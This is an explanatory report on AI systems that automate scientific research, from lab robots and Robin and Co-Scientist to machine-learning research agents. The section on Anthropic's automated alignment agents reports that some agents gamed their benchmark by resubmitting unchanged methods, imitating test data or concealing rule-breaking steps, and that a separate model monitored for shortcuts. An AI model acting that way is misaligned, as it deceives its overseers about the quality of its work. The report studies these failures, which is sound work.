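| **The evaluator** | Measured growth | Automated X-ray analysis, which critics found unreliable | Growth and mass spectrometry | Automated analysis, then tests by chemists |
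| **The judgement that the result mattered** | The team | The team, though critics disputed the novelty | The team | The system aimed at a goal chemists already valued; people judged the outcome |

### What is hard to automate

Machines do some routine laboratory work poorly, such as weighing out powders or separating a product from a mixture. Engineers may have to redesign these procedures, because copying a chemist's movements is often the wrong solution. The Liverpool team instead used mobile robots that work with the same instruments as its students. Its earlier robot had run nearly 700 experiments in eight days, but on a single type of reaction. The newer system handled several types and chose which products to pursue, though complex cases still needed a person. Cooper kept the rules for these choices simple so that they would be robust.

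Cost is another obstacle. In an interview with R&D World, Ashu Singhal, co-founder of the laboratory software company Benchling, says that about a third of experiments are repetitive enough to automate in-house, another third are better sent to an outside contractor, and the rest are one-off experiments that may never repay the cost of automation. Merck's testing of samples from vaccine trials is repetitive, and its group reports a tenfold gain in efficiency. Singhal sells software to scientists who work at the bench, so he has a reason to expect them to stay there. Byrski has the opposite commercial interest, but he also says that automating part of an ordinary laboratory achieves little.

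A person can also do the physical work while the software does the planning. Benchling's AI system designs an experiment and writes the method, waits for a scientist to carry it out, and continues when the data arrive. This avoids building a robot for each new procedure, but the work can go only as fast as the scientist.

Even with suitable robots, somebody has to decide what they may vary. *Data-science driven autonomous process optimization*, a 2021 study of a closed loop for improving a widely used carbon–carbon coupling reaction, found that choosing a meaningful, broad and unbiased set of variables was the most critical part of the process. After that, the loop needed no human intervention. In the Gemini experiment, the system did much of this work and chemists corrected its choices, but an incompatibility that neither had read about or remembered still spoiled the first round.

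Stan Jastrzębski, another founder of Molecule.one, hopes that thousands of such cycles will eventually run without people and lead to a kind of science unlike our own. Faster planning alone would not be enough. Planning the 384 experiments took half an hour, while preparing, running and analysing them took about eight days. A model that planned ten times faster would have saved 27 minutes.

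## Biomedical research assistants: Robin, Co-Scientist and Claude's enzyme finding

Even in a laboratory without robots, an AI system can do much of the work around an experiment, such as reading the literature, proposing what to test and analysing the results. On 19 May 2026, *Nature* published papers on two systems that do this: Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse in San Francisco, and Google's Co-Scientist. Both run on general-purpose language models, and people carry out the experiments.

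### Robin's search for an eye drug

Dry age-related macular degeneration is the leading cause of irreversible sight loss in developed countries, and it has few treatments. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Robin*, describe how their system looked for an existing drug that might help. It has three specialised agents. Crow writes short summaries of the literature, Falcon writes longer reports, and Finch analyses data. The user types in the name of a disease, and the work then goes as follows:

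1. Robin writes general questions about the disease, Crow answers them, and Robin lists ten mechanisms that might cause it.
2. Crow reports on a laboratory test for each mechanism. A language model acting as judge compares the reports in pairs, and Robin adopts the winner.
3. After more reading, Robin names 30 drugs to try in that test. Falcon reports on each drug, and the judge compares these reports too.
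4. People test some of the highest-ranked drugs and upload the measurements.
5. Finch analyses the data, if necessary ten times independently, and Robin uses the results to suggest follow-up experiments and further drugs.

Thirty drugs form 435 possible pairs, of which the judge sees 300 chosen at random. A statistical model then gives each drug a strength, s, chosen so that

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

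fits the judge's decisions as closely as possible. A drug with strength 3 should beat a drug with strength 1 three times out of four. This puts all 30 drugs in order even though some pairs never met.

Experts compared pairs of Robin's drug proposals, and another language model turned their choices into instructions for the judge. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten proposals were also in the experts' top ten. When shown the same pair again, the judge repeated its choice 88 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for the experts. This consistency is not evidence that the judge picks better drugs, because a judge can be consistently wrong.

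For macular degeneration, Robin targeted a layer of cells behind the retina that swallow and digest waste. These cells do this less well with age, and especially badly in people with the disease, so Robin searched for drugs that would make them swallow more. The researchers tested its top five proposals. One of them, Y-27632, which blocks an enzyme called rho kinase, made the cells swallow more. Robin then proposed measuring gene activity in the treated cells. The activity of *ABCA1*, a gene for a pump that removes fats from cells, had risen threefold. Robin also proposed more drugs, and the researchers tested ten. The best was ripasudil, another rho kinase inhibitor, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma.

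The size of ripasudil's effect is uncertain. Finch calculated that the treated cells swallowed 7.5 times as much as untreated ones, while a person analysing the same experiment got 1.75 times. The person also subtracted a background signal, but Ghareeb and colleagues describe that signal as minimal, so it doesn't seem to explain the gap. The comparison with Y-27632 is uncertain too, because the researchers used ripasudil at five times the concentration.

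The idea was new in a fairly narrow sense. Robin had read a paper showing that Y-27632 helps sluggish cells of this type swallow more, and other researchers had suggested rho kinase inhibitors for the wet form of the disease. A specialist could have made the connection, but according to Ghareeb and colleagues, nobody had proposed these inhibitors for the dry form on these grounds.

FutureHouse has since made its claims about Robin more modest. In the 2025 preprint, it claimed that Robin had automated "the key intellectual steps of the scientific process" and found a "novel treatment". In the abstract of the *Nature* version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it's happening)* (2026), it claims only that Robin automated generating hypotheses and analysing data, and it calls the drugs promising candidates. The published work includes a second hit, KL001, according to Scripps AI Enablement's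 *Robin (FutureHouse)*. No patient has received either drug for this disease as part of the work, and according to Nature Asia, the team says that preclinical and clinical trials must come next.

### What people did, and how much time Robin saved

The researchers did all the laboratory work, which involved some decisions. Robin had suggested feeding the cells fragments of light-sensing cells from the eye, but the researchers used fluorescent beads because they had them available. They also looked up suitable drug concentrations, prepared the raw gene data for analysis and told Finch what kind of analysis to run. Finch relies heavily on instructions that specialists have written and refined, which Ghareeb and colleagues list among the system's limitations.

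Kosmos, another AI system that analyses data and reads the literature, needed similar help. In one case, a scientist had to point out a column of data it had ignored. Repeating an analysis ten times, as Robin can, protects well against random errors, but all ten runs may miss the same column.

Claims that Robin speeds up research rest mainly on how fast it reads. HyperAI Super Neural's *Robin Integrates 550 Papers in 30 min, Closing the AI‑Driven Research Loop* reports that Robin reads about 550 papers in half an hour. This agrees with the preprint, in which Robin reviewed 151 papers to choose a mechanism and about 400 more to choose drugs. A person would need weeks to read that many papers closely, although a specialist would already know some of them and skip others.

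Ghareeb and colleagues did not time a human team on the same project, so there is no sound basis for claiming that Robin speeds up drug discovery as a whole by a particular factor. After the cells covered the bottom of their dish, they had to grow for another week before anyone could test a drug on them, and Robin cannot shorten that week. It could save much more laboratory time by choosing better drugs, so that fewer experiments fail. Measuring that saving would require comparing Robin's choices with drugs chosen in some other way.

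### How Co-Scientist generates, debates and ranks

Co-Scientist starts from a research goal in ordinary language, which can be a sentence or a long document with hundreds of papers attached. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, divide the work among agents that all run on Google's Gemini 2.0:

- The Generation agent searches the literature and proposes hypotheses, partly by simulating debates between scientists.
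- The Reflection agent reviews them for errors and novelty, as a referee would.
- The Ranking agent pits them against each other in pairs, with a simulated debate to decide the winner.
- The Evolution agent takes the leading hypotheses and combines, simplifies or extends them.
- The Proximity agent groups similar hypotheses and removes duplicates.
- The Meta-review agent looks for criticisms that keep recurring and passes them on to the other agents.

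Co-Scientist ranks hypotheses by Elo rating, a system from chess. Standard Elo uses the same formula as Robin's ranking, with s = 10^(R/400) for a hypothesis rated R, so a hypothesis with a 200-point lead over another would beat it about 76 per cent of the time. Robin's tournament sorts a finished list, whereas Co-Scientist sends the winners back to its Evolution agent, which returns them in a new form to compete again, so its tournament also directs the search.

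Across 203 research goals, Co-Scientist rated hypotheses from later in a run higher than earlier ones. This shows that it gets better at producing hypotheses that its own judge rates highly. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings do not measure truth, so they asked experts to rank the output of four AI systems from 1 (best) to 4 (worst) on 11 problems the experts had set. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but this was only slightly better than the 2.5 average across all four systems.

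### Leukaemia drugs and travelling genes

The laboratory tests are more informative. Gottweis and colleagues gave Co-Scientist a list of 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer, then focused on acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. They showed its top 30 candidates to oncologists, who picked five to test on cells. Three of these, binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin, reduced the cells' survival, while the other two had little or no effect.

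It is easier for a drug to work on cells in a dish than in patients. Binimetinib worked at very low concentrations in three of the four types of leukaemia cell, but an earlier clinical trial had found that it did little for patients whose leukaemia had resisted other treatment. Co-Scientist proposed giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead, but the cell tests cannot show whether it would help them.

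In a harder version of the task, the system had to suggest drugs with no previous laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Experts chose three, and one, KIRA6, was effective. It halved the survival of one type of leukaemia cell at 10 nanomoles per litre, while the same effect on healthy cells took 180. Gottweis and colleagues think this 18-fold difference may provide a margin of safety. But two of the other three types of leukaemia cell required 870 and 1,750, doses that would also harm healthy cells.

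The success rate of three out of five is hard to judge because there is no baseline. Gottweis and colleagues compared Co-Scientist's written hypotheses with those of other general-purpose models and with experts' best guesses. They report no laboratory comparison with specialised drug-repurposing methods, or with five drugs picked by the same oncologists without the list. Many compounds kill cancer cells in a dish, so a much simpler method might well have matched this result. Because the oncologists chose which drugs to test, it is also hard to say how much of the success is due to the system.

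Another experiment tested Co-Scientist's reasoning more directly. Some pieces of bacterial DNA travel between cells in virus-like shells and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London had discovered how one family of them, called cf-PICIs, reaches so many species of bacteria, but had not yet published it. They gave Co-Scientist a little background and asked it for an explanation. Two days later, its top hypothesis matched the team's finding that these pieces of DNA use the tails of many different phages, the viruses that infect bacteria.

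This is a better test than most because the answer was unpublished, so Co-Scientist could not have looked it up. But it is a single case, chosen by people who knew that the question had a good answer and which facts were relevant. Both scientists also co-authored the Co-Scientist paper. A researcher who starts without the answer has to decide whether the question is worth asking, which the experiment did not test.

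### Which design moves more easily to a new question

Robin's steps closely fit drug repurposing. It looks for a mechanism, then a cell test, then an existing drug, and its judge was trained on experts' opinions about drugs. The first version could choose which agent to call next, but it nearly always called them in the same order, so the team replaced it with a fixed program. To run Robin on a new disease, a user only has to change the disease name. But the answer to the question about travelling genes doesn't involve a drug, so somebody would have to rewrite much of the workflow before Robin could attempt it.

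Co-Scientist's agents perform general tasks, such as proposing, criticising and comparing hypotheses, that are useful for almost any question. Its user can change both the goal and the criteria for a good hypothesis. This design should adapt more easily to new problems, and most of the evidence supports this. The same system handled leukaemia drugs, the gene-transfer question and a search for new drug targets in liver fibrosis (scarring of the liver). In the liver project, experts chose three of its proposals, and drugs based on two of them reduced scarring in miniature livers grown from human cells.

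There is less evidence for Robin. Ghareeb and colleagues had it generate hypotheses for ten more diseases but report laboratory results only for macular degeneration. All ten are also the kind of problem Robin was built for. Its component agents may be more widely applicable than the full system, because literature search and data analysis have uses well beyond drug discovery.

No one seems to have given Robin and Co-Scientist the same new question. Co-Scientist's range is also less certain than its 203 goals suggest, because most were biomedical, with some in mathematics and physics, and the evidence of improvement across the full set comes from the system's own ratings. Unlike Co-Scientist, Robin analyses raw experimental data and revises its proposals accordingly. A system that stops at a hypothesis can work across fields more easily, because it does not have to handle each field's instruments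 and data formats.

### About 950 agents look for something interesting

In September 2026, Anthropic's new biology laboratory gave the company's model Claude a much looser task than either of these. It asked Claude to find interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, in public databases of genetic sequences. These enzymes were a promising target because biotechnologists use them widely and because, in bacteria, they often work with a partner protein and pieces of RNA encoded nearby.

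Goel (2026) reports in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* that about 950 agents examined more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases in 21 hours. They narrowed them to about 3,500 candidates and wrote detailed reports on 20. While reading raw DNA, one agent noticed a sequence that repeated at regular intervals beside the gene for one of the enzymes. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps and searched the literature for an earlier description. Anthropic named the arrangement ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptase. It consists of the enzyme, the repeats and a neighbouring gene of unknown function, and occurs in unusually large phages.

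The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Laboratory results indicate that the phage copies them into separate short pieces of RNA. Nobody yet knows what ART does. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company suspected a new gene-editing mechanism. But Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota said the preliminary results do not demonstrate gene editing (quoted in Scripps News, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*).

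People chose the enzyme family and the databases for the search, but they left the agents to work out what counted as interesting. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that ordinary software for searching these databases sorts sequences by features its designers chose in advance, so it misses other kinds of anomaly. Claude had no list of features to look for. According to the session transcripts, it recognised the repeats as odd by reading the DNA.

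Claude's enzyme finding is only partial evidence against the need for retraining. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) mentions no training for this search, but says that the laboratory's team also works on training Claude in biology. That training may have partly prepared Claude for the search.

| | Robin | Co-Scientist | Claude's enzyme search |
|---|---|---|---|
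| **The question** | People named the disease; Robin chose the mechanism | Scientists wrote each research goal | People chose the enzyme family and asked for interesting examples |
| **The form of the answer** | An existing drug and a cell test for it, fixed by the workflow | A ranked list of hypotheses with proposed experiments | Left largely open; the agents wrote reports on 20 candidates |
| **The data or training** | Published papers and new laboratory results; no retraining reported | Published papers and, for cancer, a list of approved drugs; no retraining reported | Public sequence databases; general training in biology, but none reported for this search |
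| **The evaluator** | A language model guided by experts' choices, then cell tests by people | The system's own tournament, then experts and laboratory tests | The agents' judgement, then laboratory tests by people |
| **The judgement that the result mattered** | Doctors, long before | The scientists who set the goals | The agents picked the candidates; scientists still disagree about their importance |

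### The Copenhagen group's claim

Parts of ART were already in the literature. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* reports that a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* had described a reverse transcriptase in a giant phage called MarsHill and a non-coding stretch of DNA next to it. Anthropic says its new contribution is recognizing the repeats and the partner gene as parts of one system.

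Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his group had made that discovery too. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he says the group had studied these enzymes for four years and had identified the RNA molecules and the associated protein more than a year earlier. It had not published any of this. Its members had regularly used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key findings with it in the process. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Mestre had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript on the enzymes. He worries that Anthropic used this material to train later models.

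Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its biologists have no access to them. Mestre's work was unpublished, so the first point is consistent with his account. The other two contradict his suspicion, but outsiders cannot check them, as in OpenAI's similar dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations.

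The transcripts of the search show the agent noticing the repeats in the DNA in front of it, which is good evidence that nobody told it the answer during the search. They cannot show whether something in its training had made it more likely to notice that pattern. Yoon and colleagues traced the behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This suggests a general ability to spot repeats, but does not rule out that training had made the agent more likely to notice this particular pattern.

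If Anthropic's account of the training is correct, Mestre's earlier work only slightly weakens the result as evidence about framing, because Claude would have found in a day, from a vague request, something that specialists had independently thought worth years of study. If his drafts were in the training data, the Copenhagen group had supplied the most important part of the framing, the knowledge that these enzymes were worth a closer look.

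## Machine-learning research done by AI agents

Machine learning is probably the easiest science to automate after mathematics. An experiment usually means writing a program that trains a model, running it on rented processors and measuring the result. A language model can do all of this without a robot or a week's wait for cells to grow. Many results are also scores, such as the share of test questions that a trained model answers correctly. A score is less conclusive than a proof, because training involves chance and the same method can score differently on two runs. A high score also doesn't show whether the method would work on other data.

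So far, agents have done well when people set the scoring criteria in advance and badly when the agents had to decide what counted as a good answer.

### The AI Scientist and its templates

The first version of The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its academic partners released in 2024, needed a template from people. The template was a working program that reproduced a simple training run, such as training a small language model on the works of Shakespeare. The system proposed variations, rated each from 1 to 10 for interest, novelty and feasibility, and dropped any too close to published work. It then planned up to five experiments, ran them by editing the template, and wrote a paper. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *The AI Scientist-v2* that somebody had to write a new template for each new topic area, as we would expect if people frame each new kind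 of problem.

The second version writes its own starting program. An agent acting as manager takes the work through four stages:

1. Get a basic prototype to run.
2. Tune its settings until training is stable on at least two datasets.
3. Carry out the main experiments.
4. Remove or change parts of the method to see which ones matter.

In each stage, the software builds a tree of programs. If a program crashes, or if a model that can read images flags its charts as misleading, the software marks the program as buggy and may try to repair it later. It refines the programs that work, and a language model chooses the best one as the starting point for the next stage. In the first version, each change built on the one before.

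The system needed a template for only about a year. The second version still depends on people for most of its data, because its instructions tell it to use public datasets from the Hugging Face website whenever possible.

### One accepted paper out of three

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* paper on both versions, reports a test of the second version at a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The team prompted the system with the workshop's theme, which was the limitations of deep learning, including ideas that had not worked. Three of the 43 papers under review came from the system, and reviewers knew that some submissions were AI-generated but not which ones. Two of the three scored too low for acceptance. The other received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which were high enough, and the team withdrew it as planned.

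The successful paper tested whether penalising large jumps between a model's successive internal states during training would make it better at combining familiar parts in new ways. On made-up arithmetic problems, the penalty did not significantly improve performance and sometimes made it worse. The reviewers valued the negative result but wanted a better explanation of why the method had been expected to work. Yamada and colleagues also found errors in the figure captions and a possible overlap between datasets.

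Peer review was fairly easy to pass here. The workshop accepted 70 per cent of submissions, compared with 32 per cent at the main conference, so about two out of three papers of average quality would have been accepted. The team judged none of its three papers good enough for the main conference.

People had also picked out the most promising work at every stage. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, say that Sakana's researchers chose three of the system's 40 ideas. Lu and colleagues reply, in effect, that without this filtering the system would have produced the same papers and others, at greater cost. That is true, but somebody would still have had to find the good ones, and the one-in-three rate applies only to papers that people had already selected.

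Sakana's team also built an automated reviewer. It agreed with real decisions on 2025 conference papers about as well as human reviewers had agreed with one another in an earlier experiment, with balanced accuracy of 66 per cent in both cases. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on accepted papers and the accuracy on rejected ones, so guessing scores about 50 per cent. But the automated reviewer erred more often towards leniency, approving 52 per cent of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17 per cent for human reviewers. Lu and colleagues use its scores to show that newer models write better papers. A lenient reviewer can still rank papers correctly, but this one would be a poor guide to which ones deserve publication.

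Outside assessments have been less favourable. According to *AI Scientist v2*, a web page about the system, Beel and colleagues found that 42 per cent of experiments failed because of coding errors. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object to using peer-review acceptance as the test. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Developers can also submit many generated papers and mention only the acceptances. Sakana avoided this problem by disclosing its two failures, but one acceptance is still weak evidence that the system is reliable.

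### Four ideas with little scaffold

Trehan and Chopra, of the research group Lossfunk, wanted to see how far models could get with simple tools and few instructions specific to the problem. Six agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed ideas, turned them into hypotheses, planned experiments, judged the output, revised the plan and outlined a paper. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, wrote and ran the experiments. The ideas came from combining pairs of recent papers in three fields, and people chose four of them after consulting authors of the source papers. Three of the four failed:

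- One idea concerned cooperation between agents that have never met, with the card game Hanabi as the test. The coding agent kept going back to an abandoned version of the game software, even after instructions to use another.
- Another was a way of planning ahead in unpredictable environments. Training was so slow that it completed less than 1 per cent of its steps in an hour, and the agent replaced the search method at the heart of the idea with a simpler one. The test was also too easy, since the new method and the old one both scored almost perfectly.
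- A third would have changed how a model learns from images of its surroundings. The agent fed the system rewards of zero by mistake, so part of it learned nothing. The standard method used for comparison performed 95 per cent below its published level.

The fourth idea was a way to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to ignore its safety training. The detector asks the model the same thing several times, groups the answers by meaning and computes their entropy,

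H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …),

where p₁ is the share of answers in the first group, and so on. Five refusals out of five give H = 0, while three refusals and two harmful answers give about 0.67. The hope was that a jailbreak would make the model waver and so raise H. In fact the detector missed 85 to 98 per cent of jailbreaks, mostly because a well-trained model refuses in nearly the same words every time.

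When the first experiment failed, the revision agent changed the question from whether the detector worked to why it didn't. The agent had reframed its own problem on a small scale, and the new question led to a paper. Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted the paper along with 47 of the other 253 valid submissions. Three of the paper's four reviewers, including the only human, rated it a borderline accept.

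Trehan and Chopra estimate that AI did at least 95 per cent of the experimental design, execution and writing, which seems high. They chose this idea because it looked feasible, had to point out meaningless output that the agents had not flagged, and edited the paper with Claude Code in two rounds, partly to tone down its claims. Four ideas are also too few to estimate a success rate, and the models dated from 2025.

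### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis and colleagues devised a test they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public, and researchers who wrote the paper graded the result. The agent could not look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same question. The test does not depend on a fixed score or anonymous reviewers. They ran it on two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026.

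One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to build a detector that warns when new data differ from the data a model has learned from, in this case for TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables. The original authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for calls to the language model, additional credit for graphics processors, and web access.

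The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People had to step in only for logistics, such as a bug in the scaffold, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. Nine of the 11 collaborators who had answered the relevant question beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. Outdated software, which had stopped Lossfunk's agents, was evidently no longer such an obstacle.

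The research was much worse than the engineering. On a scale of 1 to 6, the personas paper scored 2 and the TabPFN paper scored 1, and both authors rejected them without hesitation. They thought the initial hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas. But the agents tested them on small samples they had picked by hand or generated artificially, and gave up when the results were poor. The personas agent had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

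The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but in fifteen rounds of revision their own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance. Neither agent started again, although both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. They reported their results honestly, though, and produced some findings that interested the authors. One was that training a model only on the style of misaligned answers did not make it misbehave more widely.

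GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, failed in similar ways on a repeat of the TabPFN test. It did find a real dataset to work on, but it used up its whole budget in just over two days. The failures are therefore unlikely to be specific to one model or scaffold.

The study has several limitations. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they disclose this. The agents had to submit a paper and had no option to report failure. The study also covered only two questions, a very small sample that Kirgis and colleagues plan to extend with stronger models.

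### Ten alignment failures with a score

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an Anthropic study also published in August 2026, had nearly the opposite outcome with the same model, Claude Opus 4.8. Agents worked on ten ways in which language models misbehave, including lying under pressure, agreeing with a user's false beliefs and giving in to jailbreaks. They had to find training methods that reduced each failure in a small model without making it less capable.

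People defined both the failures and the measure of success. For each failure, the researchers selected three to five benchmarks, which are standard tests with a score. On each benchmark, a method's result is the share of the possible improvement that it achieves:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The overall score is the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark. With three benchmarks, shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1)^(1/3), or about 0.43, compared with an ordinary average of 0.63. If any share is zero or less, the overall score is too. An agent therefore gains little from a method that does well on some benchmarks but badly on another.

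For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their code and results. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. A separate copy of the model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the benchmark questions. The agent then had about 30 minutes of training time on one processor, and then an evaluator returned the score.

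The agents improved the score on all ten failures. Their top methods also beat the untrained model on an unseen benchmark, and the methods that the researchers selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, the methods only reduced the failures, so a model may still lie, though less often.

The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety for ideas on seven of the failures, and the agents' best methods beat the best human ideas on all seven. On deception, Anthropic says, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the human researchers 20 per cent. The conditions were far from equal, because each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not improve it after seeing a result, while the agents' best method came from roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct comparison.

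In the other comparison, 30 runs that started from a human idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, so expert guidance on where to begin seems to have added little. The choice of benchmarks mattered much more. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, their methods did not generalise to other tests.

Chen and colleagues excluded 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs for cheating. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a better score by chance, some built training data that imitated the benchmark, and some concealed a step that broke the rules.

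Chen and colleagues chose failures that already had good tests, which is why their title says "well-characterized". Their results therefore don't show that agents can do alignment research in general. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much of this research consists of vague tasks whose results are hard to check. Agents could then make systematic errors that nobody notices, and people would wrongly believe that they had made a system safe.

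### What the same model could and couldn't do

Opus 4.8 failed on the two NeurIPS questions and succeeded on the ten alignment failures. The comparison is imperfect because the scaffolds differed and improving on an untrained small model is easier than publishing at a top conference. But the NeurIPS agents went wrong mostly in decisions that Chen and colleagues had made in advance for their own agents: which data to test on, what would count as success, and whether a result was good enough to stop.

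| | The AI Scientist, second version | Lossfunk | Shadow evaluations | Anthropic's alignment agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The question** | People gave a theme; the system proposed ideas | People chose the fields and picked from the agents' ideas | The original authors wrote it | People chose ten failures |
| **The form of the answer** | A workshop paper | A conference paper | A conference paper | A program that trains a small model |
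| **The data or training** | Mostly public datasets; no retraining of the system reported | Public datasets; no retraining of the agents reported | Data the agents chose or generated; no retraining of the agents reported | Data the agents gathered or built; small models trained, but no retraining of the agents reported |
| **The evaluator** | Language models, then workshop reviewers | Language models and the team, then AI and human reviewers | AI reviewers, then the original authors | Benchmarks that people selected |
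| **The judgement that the result mattered** | The team filtered the output; reviewers judged it | The team, with advice from other researchers | The original authors | Safety researchers, beforehand |

None of these projects reports retraining its agents for a new question, so the retraining part of the claim fails in machine learning too. People chose the broad topic in every project, but they built much more of the task in some projects than in others.

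### The laboratories' own figures

OpenAI and Anthropic measure how much of their own research their models do. People set the tasks for OpenAI's "automated research intern", and Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that they still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. This figure excludes tasks that agents failed even with help.

Anthropic said the same month that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Leads" here means working under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The figure also measures work rather than progress. If a laboratory finds that agents are good at improving a score, it will probably give them more of that work, so the share can rise even if the agents get no better at open-ended questions.

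Outsiders can check little of this. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had saved researchers several weeks by helping to train a smaller model, but did not mention this in the model's 81-page safety report. They also point out that outsiders don't know how much of the work at leading laboratories is open-ended and how much is aimed at improving a known score. If it is mostly the latter, agents could speed up AI development considerably without being able to write a good NeurIPS paper.

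Jeff Dean and three other former Google researchers founded Discovery Loop in August 2026 to automate the cycle of proposing an experiment, running it and learning from the result. The company expects its approach to solve "any learning loop with measurable outcomes" in science and engineering, starting with its own machine-learning software. This approach depends on somebody having already found the right thing to measure. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Jeff Dean’s Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research* that later targets include better medicines and cheaper solar energy, for which many of the measurements would have to come from laboratories.

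The company has published little evidence. In *Our Seed Round*, Dean (2026) reports more than 5,000 automated improvement loops. He also says that the company's 43 staff are at least ten times as productive per person, on "various metrics", as people he has seen elsewhere. He does not identify the metrics or say how many of the loops improved anything. The company has shared some early results privately with a small group of other companies.

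## Agents given a whole field and no problem

In the work described so far, people gave each system a question, a theme or a score to improve, although the question in the search for new enzymes was very loose. In 2026, two researchers at Purdue University gave agents little more than the name of a field and left them to find both problems and answers.

### A scope, some papers and no stopping point

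Gusev and Bernal Neira, who ran the experiment, work on optimisation. They had already built several generations of research tools in which a person directed the work and checked each result before the next step. None of these got far enough to judge. They then dropped almost all of that structure and gave ordinary coding agents three things:

1. **A scope.** The narrowest was a single topic, quantum interior-point methods for sparse problems. These are quantum-computer versions of a standard family of optimisation algorithms. The widest was a whole field, such as mixed-integer nonlinear programming, which covers optimisation problems with curved relationships in which some unknowns must be whole numbers.
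2. **Resources.** The agents had a collection of papers, which they had usually assembled themselves, along with specialist software and permission to look for more of both.
3. **A standing instruction.** The prompt asked for substantial, original and correct contributions. A fresh agent with no memory of the work had to review every result, and a publishable result was a milestone rather than a reason to stop.

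Most runs used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and the earliest used GPT-5.6 Sol. Everything ran on one machine, and the subscriptions cost $800 a month. At per-token prices, the first four weeks would have cost more than $15,000.

By 25 September, the agents had produced material for 45 papers in five theoretical areas, including 22 complete drafts. Of the 45, 37 were in the two optimisation areas. Molecular thermodynamics, transport theory and aggregation kinetics (how particles clump together) yielded one complete draft each, so there is much less evidence that the method works outside optimisation. The agents may have produced fewer drafts in these areas only because they spent less time on them.

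The thermodynamics draft is fairly typical. It concerns how large a heat bath must be for the usual formulas to hold when a system of size N can be in either of two phases. Earlier work showed that a bath of order N² is enough. The draft claims that the true threshold for the systems it covers is of order N^(3/2). If N is 10,000, that is 100 times smaller.

In the sixth area, catalysis by solid materials, Gusev and Bernal Neira asked the agents for experimental programmes instead of results. The agents screened more than thirty directions and proposed eight programmes, four of them in a ranked document. Nobody has run the experiments. A plan that looks sound can fail in the laboratory, as Gemini's first round of reactions showed, so these proposals are weak evidence that the agents can choose good experiments.

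### How much people have checked

Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part of the output they have reviewed, but they have not reviewed all of it. They do not claim that all of it is correct or new. Some results have Lean proofs, but the researchers have not yet confirmed that the formal statements match the claims in the drafts. They expect the drafts to do about as well in review as a batch of human submissions, with some failing.

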